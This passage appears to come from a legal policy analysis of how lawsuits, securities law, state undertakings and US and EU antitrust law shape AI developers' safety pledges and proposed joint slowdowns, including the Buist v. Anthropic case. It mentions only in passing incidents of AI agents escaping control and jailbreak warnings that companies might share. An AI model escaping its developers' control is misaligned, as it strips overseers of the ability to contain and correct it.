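In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. One proposed order would stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they share human values (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*). The order would bind only OpenAI, so it could slow the company without giving it any reason to trust its competitors.

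Competitors can also sue each other over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. A developer that paid for outside tests could sue a rival that took its customers by falsely advertising such tests. The developer suing would have to show that the rival's claim was a factual statement in advertising and that it harmed the developer's own business. A pledge about internal research would rarely meet these requirements.

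### Promises to investors

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them, and the ban on fraud covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. American regulators have applied the ban to safety claims. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the Brazilian mining company Vale over a 2019 dam collapse that killed 270 people. The commission alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits, obtained fraudulent stability certificates and assured investors that its dams met strict standards. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.

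The rules become stricter when a company first offers shares to the public. If its registration document contains a material false statement, investors can usually recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic and OpenAI would face this rule if they went public in the United States.

Rivals could learn more from a company's prospectus than from a pledge on its website, because the company may not mislead investors by claiming safeguards it lacks or by hiding a real commitment to pause that could cost it billions. If it promises the public that it will stop for safety's sake but does not warn investors of the financial risk, rivals have reason to doubt the promise.

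Such lawsuits mostly fail against vague assurances, because courts tend to dismiss a phrase like "safety is our priority" as puffery, a boast that no reasonable investor relies on. Investors sue over money they lost, so the law also does little about a broken pledge that doesn't lower the share price.

### Undertakings to attorneys general

OpenAI made more enforceable promises in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to block its restructuring. They had power over it because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. A non-profit foundation kept control of the new company, and OpenAI agreed to several conditions:

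- A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards or halt the release of a model.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of important changes in how the company is run.

Unlike the charter's promise to stop competing, these undertakings are judged by an outside party with legal powers and a stake in the outcome. They also give rivals some protection against a quiet withdrawal. But they specify who decides and on what grounds, not how safe a release must be, so the committee could lawfully approve a release that competitors consider reckless.

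The directors' duty also depends on how the mission is worded. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The remaining goal of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity arguably still requires safety, but a director could now more easily argue that speed also serves the mission.

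Google, Meta and Anthropic never needed permission to convert from a charity, so the attorneys general had no similar opportunity to extract promises from them. Such promises can make one developer more predictable, but they can't impose matching obligations on the rest of the industry.

### Would companies promise less?

If the law punishes broken promises, a company can protect itself by making fewer of them or wording them loosely. Suppose a pledge to test every model for 60 days would bring a developer $50 million in extra business, and breaking it would cost $1 billion. The developer would expect to gain from the pledge only if it thought the chance of breaking it was below 5%. If breaking it would cost only $100 million, that threshold would rise to 50%.

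Stronger liability therefore leads companies to make fewer pledges, but makes each pledge more informative. Rivals often benefit, since a promise that is almost as likely to be broken as kept gives them little reason to slow down. The loss is greater when a careful company stays silent because it can't predict what its tests will find. Its rivals then learn nothing about its plans and may assume the worst.

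Anthropic's new policy loosens its earlier promises by describing its safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic attributed the change to competition, politics and the difficulty of the safeguards. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed, but the case is poor evidence that liability caused the change.

An earlier episode shows why the law should not punish every breach equally. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. A heavy fine for those three days would have given other companies a reason to make vaguer promises, such as testing "regularly", and to keep quiet about delays.

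Legislators can reduce the problem by making the most important promises compulsory. Laws that require developers to publish and follow a safety framework already do this in part. For other promises, legislators could reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment and treat prompt public admissions leniently. They could also require companies to give notice before lowering a published standard. California lets a developer publish such a change up to 30 days afterwards. If developers had to publish it 90 days beforehand, they could still lower the standard, but their rivals would find out before the change put them at a disadvantage.

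## Antitrust limits on safety agreements between rivals

A developer can pledge on its own to slow down without violating antitrust law, but if it makes the same pledge in return for a rival's, both may be breaking the law. So companies that would be careful if their competitors did the same can't simply exchange promises, however good their reasons.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so American courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

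Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking what effect they had. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group. Once a plaintiff proves that companies made such an agreement, their good motives are not a defense.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, but the plaintiff still wins by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants win most of these cases, so the court's choice of test matters a great deal.

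An agreement to slow AI development could fall under either the per se rule or the rule of reason. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see it as a restriction on output, and that its form matters. A promise to slow down together looks far worse than a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable. But courts usually reserve per se treatment for restraints they know well, and delaying research for safety is unfamiliar.

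Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved. Suppose 20 million people pay for AI subscriptions, and an illegal agreement to slow development makes each subscription worth $1 a month less for six months. The loss is $120 million, so the damages are $360 million. A developer could therefore owe far more for agreeing with rivals to be careful than for violating SB 53, for which California can seek at most $1 million per violation. The Justice Department can also prosecute, though it normally reserves criminal charges for clear cases such as price-fixing.

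### Why safety is a weak defence

The Supreme Court rejected a version of the race-to-the-bottom argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, resulting in unsafe buildings and bridges.

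The Court did not consider whether this was true, because it held that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effects on competition. The rule does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Congress can regulate an industry that competition makes dangerous, but the competitors may not regulate it themselves.

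AI developers that agreed to slow down would face the same objection. They could try to argue instead that safety benefits competition. A common test that made reliable certificates possible would help customers recognise carefully tested models, as in the earlier lemons example, and a court can weigh that benefit. A later release date is much harder to present as a benefit to competition.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between rivals, because competitors that jointly control the pace of a technology can delay its safety features as well as its other features. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as a joint effort to develop that equipment. They settled the case the same year without admitting the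 charge.

### Five kinds of cooperation

Safety cooperation becomes riskier as it moves from technical facts to decisions about what to build and when to sell it.

| Cooperation | What could make it illegal | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | The companies also reveal prices, release dates or research plans | Low |
| Common test methods | Members design the tests to shut out a competitor | Low to moderate |
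| A shared auditor | The auditor passes one client's plans to another, or coordinates their decisions | Moderate |
| Joint release conditions | Companies give up the freedom to decide when to release a model | High |
| An agreed limit on computing power or pace | Slowing competition is the purpose of the agreement | Very high |

An analysis on Mondaq makes roughly the same distinction. It compares reports of incidents, model flaws and defensive techniques to the cybersecurity information that companies already share. Discussions of capabilities, release dates, training spending and the pace of innovation are closer to what antitrust law forbids. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is therefore fairly safe, as long as members reporting incidents, such as an agent's escape, don't also share their release plans.

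Standards, even seemingly harmless ones such as common tests, can exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and won the vote by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the companies stand. An AI standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would exclude everyone who publishes model weights, so whoever wrote it would need good evidence that the requirement reduced risk.

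Sharing an auditor carries fairly little antitrust risk if each developer hires it separately and decides alone how to act on the findings. The risk becomes serious if the auditor tells one client how close another's unreleased model is to release, or if all the clients have promised to stop work when the auditor says so, as in one version of coordinated pausing. An agreement made through a third party is still subject to antitrust law. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), an appeals court found that toy makers had agreed among themselves to restrict sales to discount stores, even though the retailer had arranged it, because each took part on condition that the others did. Identical safety terms from a cloud provider or insurer are therefore less risky when that company wants them for its own reasons than when its customers have planned them together.

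Joint release conditions might survive the rule of reason. If four developers agreed not to release any model until it passed a certain test, they would still compete on price and quality, and they could argue that the test protects customers. But a plaintiff could answer that publishing the test results and letting customers choose would also protect customers, with less harm to competition.

A limit on the pace of development is the hardest to defend. According to Holland & Knight, developers might jointly limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. All three determine who will have the best model. The conditional contract described earlier would make such a limit even harder to defend in court, because a term that binds nobody until everyone signs is close to perfect proof of an agreement.

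### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei called for the kinds of cooperation that carry the most antitrust risk in his essay of 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps, beginning with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination between frontier developers with help from the US and other democratic governments, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In the second step, he hoped the developers would agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

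He knew that the second step was a legal problem. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes his suggestion that the government mediate the discussions, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations might not be enough, because if the companies then agreed to limit their training runs, they would also need protection for the agreement itself.

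Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, but *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes them as endorsing "variations" on Amodei's idea. Altman agreed that developers should pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk backed Amodei publicly, while Hassabis supported a path towards more coordination on safety, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

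On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but could start work without them or an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and he thought these talks needed no waiver. The talks seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or stop development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which draws on a Bloomberg report.

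### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, which the suit calls SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of Section 1, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a paid subscription to one of these services since 12 September.

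The plaintiffs seek triple damages and a court order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power for training, or release dates. The order would still let each company take safety measures independently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety's sake, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is very close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

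The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual because it is all public. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and executives' statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

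#### Can public statements amount to an agreement?

Competitors can form an illegal agreement in public and without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients, and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors largely did so. The Supreme Court held that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan that they know depends on joint action, even if they never speak to each other.

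But similar behaviour is not enough to prove an agreement. A company may watch its rivals, predict what they will do and follow them, as long as it decides for itself. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement and not merely parallel decisions. In one case, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for checked bags if Delta did so first. Delta did, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and a judge let their case go forward in 2010, but they lost in 2017 because they couldn't prove that the airlines had made an agreement.

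The case against the AI companies has a similar weakness. Amodei made his proposal partly conditional on government help, and Altman's most definite promise was to admit evaluators, which does not by itself slow AI development. Neither named a date, a quantity of computing power or a model. Asking whether a plan is legal is also poor evidence that anyone carried it out. The weeks of private talks may help the plaintiffs more, if a judge lets them demand the records.

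The subscribers could argue that two later events, OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay to its next model, resulted from the agreement, but each company had safety reasons of its own. The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement gave them worse products, and they sued only six days after Amodei's essay appeared.

So far the public record looks more like an invitation than an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an unaccepted invitation under a different law, but subscribers can't sue on that basis. The FTC did act in 2006, after the head of an advertising company used a call with investors to propose ending a price war.

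In *Buist*, SpaceXAI has since tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send the claims against it to arbitration. The plaintiffs objected on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The judge's ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

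Even a weak lawsuit can affect how much rivals trust each other, because lawyers may now advise executives to say less about what they would do if a competitor slowed down. Antitrust law allows a company to be careful because it expects its rivals to be, but it restricts direct exchanges of promises, which are the easiest way to create that expectation. Public audit reports and legally required disclosures avoid this problem because each company can read them and decide for itself how to respond.

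### Who thinks an exemption is necessary?

Some developers have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The argument for such an exemption is that a company cannot safely join a pacing agreement while subscribers can sue for triple damages, and *Buist* suggests that this fear is reasonable.

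Altman is probably right that rival developers can begin work on evaluators, shared warnings and common tests without an antitrust exemption. Amodei's view conflicts with this less than it seems to, because he is probably right that joint limits on progress would need one.

Antitrust enforcers are sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. The danger is real, because companies allowed to discuss each other's training plans could also learn when they can compete less without falling behind. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request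 for an exemption a ruse.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, sounded more open to cooperation on safety. He thinks existing law leaves room for it, and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". His department was also considering new guidance.

Two Biden administration officials reached a similar conclusion. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He also argued that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". That is true of a company willing to accept the disadvantage of acting alone, but his argument doesn't cover cases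 where caution only makes sense if competitors are cautious too. Existing law allows companies to share warnings but forbids them from agreeing to slow down.

Others want clearer guidance but no exemption. This was the most common answer among the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One suggested that the agencies answer promptly when companies ask about a plan in advance, but also noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the engineers' case arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and warned that allowing this balancing for AI would open antitrust law to every other social goal. The answers are anonymous and selected, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

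### Lawful routes

Developers can reduce the legal risk of cooperating in several ways, and Miller thinks these allow more cooperation than the debate over a waiver suggests.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A described plan, from action by the Justice Department | Suits by the FTC, states and customers |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Sharing of technical threat information, in the eyes of both federal agencies | Private suits; anything about pace or release dates |
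| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, from per se treatment and triple damages | Ordinary damages; limits on members' other research |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever conduct Congress describes | Anything beyond its terms; foreign law |
| Law that binds every developer | Compliance with the law | Private agreements that go further |

#### Letters and guidance

A company that asks for a business review letter describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. The answer can come quickly in an emergency, as in April 2020, when the department took less than a week to approve a plan by medical suppliers to work together on shortages during the pandemic. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. But neither agency can promise that customers won't sue, as they did in *Buist*. A favourable letter may still help persuade a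 judge.

In a 2014 statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. They distinguished this information from prices, output and business plans. Woodward has mentioned the statement as a possible model for AI. A similar statement would suit warnings about jailbreaks and escaped agents, but it would not help developers who want to agree on a delay.

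Meeting with officials does not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and federal officials knew about the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that even tacit approval by officials would not have made it legal. Likewise, the signatories of the White House accord promised to meet to set standards, but Trump's signature does not exempt their decisions from the Sherman Act.

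#### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge genuine joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the two agencies within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. In the earlier example, damages would fall from $360 million to $120 million.

Developers could use the Act to build better evaluations together. They could not easily use it to slow down, because it does not cover terms that restrict a member's other research unless the venture needs them to protect confidential information. Holland & Knight therefore describe its protection as partial. The Act also protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. The safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning might therefore be better protected than the three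 companies themselves.

#### Exemptions

Only Congress can create an exemption that also stops private federal antitrust suits. It did so in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies that exchange technical details of cyber threats. Congress had extended that Act only until 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the defence bill that the House passed would keep it in force through 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version.

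Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a similar exemption for AI. It would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Most of Ferguson's objection does not apply to an exemption this narrow, since newcomers lose little when large companies warn each other about biological threats. The exemption would not legalise an agreement between developers to limit the pace of AI development.

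Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might protect safety agreements between rival AI developers. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. For AI, the government would have to find a possible direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no arrangement that restricts competition less would work. Trump is unlikely to allow an agreement to slow AI development, since he has dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "HOAX".

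#### A law that needs no agreement

A law that requires every developer to wait 60 days avoids the antitrust problem because the developers have not agreed with each other to wait. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to rent control in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords who charge no more than the legal maximum are obeying the city rather than conspiring with each other, even though a private agreement on the same rents would be illegal.

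Companies may also campaign together for such a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not cover genuine joint efforts to influence legislation, even if the legislation would hurt competitors. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

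Legislation is the safest route to a limit on pace, but it is slow. Amodei's November essay concentrates on this route. The FRONTIER Act would bind all frontier developers to its basic duties, but in September Obernolte was still hoping for a committee hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill also sets no general limit on pace, so developers that wanted one would still have to agree on it privately.

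### European law

Any agreement between the leading developers would also have to comply with EU law, because they all sell in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint slowdown fits that description well. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, more than three times the maximum under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

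Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty contains a written exception. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

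Europe's washing machine makers met these conditions in 1999. Companies with over 95% of the market had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission allowed the agreement, partly because it estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of more efficient machines. The companies still competed on price, brand and performance. AI developers could use the case to defend a shared safety minimum, such as a promise not to sell models that fail an agreed test.

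Rival AI developers would find it harder to defend an agreement to limit technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had treated a restriction of technical development alone as a cartel. The case is not an exact match, because the carmakers were holding back an environmental improvement while AI developers would be holding back a risk, but it shows that companies can break EU antitrust law without fixing prices.

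The last two conditions are especially hard for a pacing agreement to meet. A slowdown works only if every important rival joins, but the more rivals join, the more competition it may eliminate. The developers would also have to show that they needed a joint limit because separate pledges backed by independent audits would not have been enough.

In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined several proposals for cooperation under EU law, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project. They found conflicts with competition law, but argued that companies could reduce many of them by designing the cooperation carefully. For instance, a developer that helps a rival with safety tests harms competition less than one that leaves the market and hands over its staff.

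Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, and they learn of a mistake only when the Commission or a court disagrees. An American exemption would not protect them in the EU, so if Congress allowed the leading developers to agree on a pause, they would still have to defend it under EU competition law.
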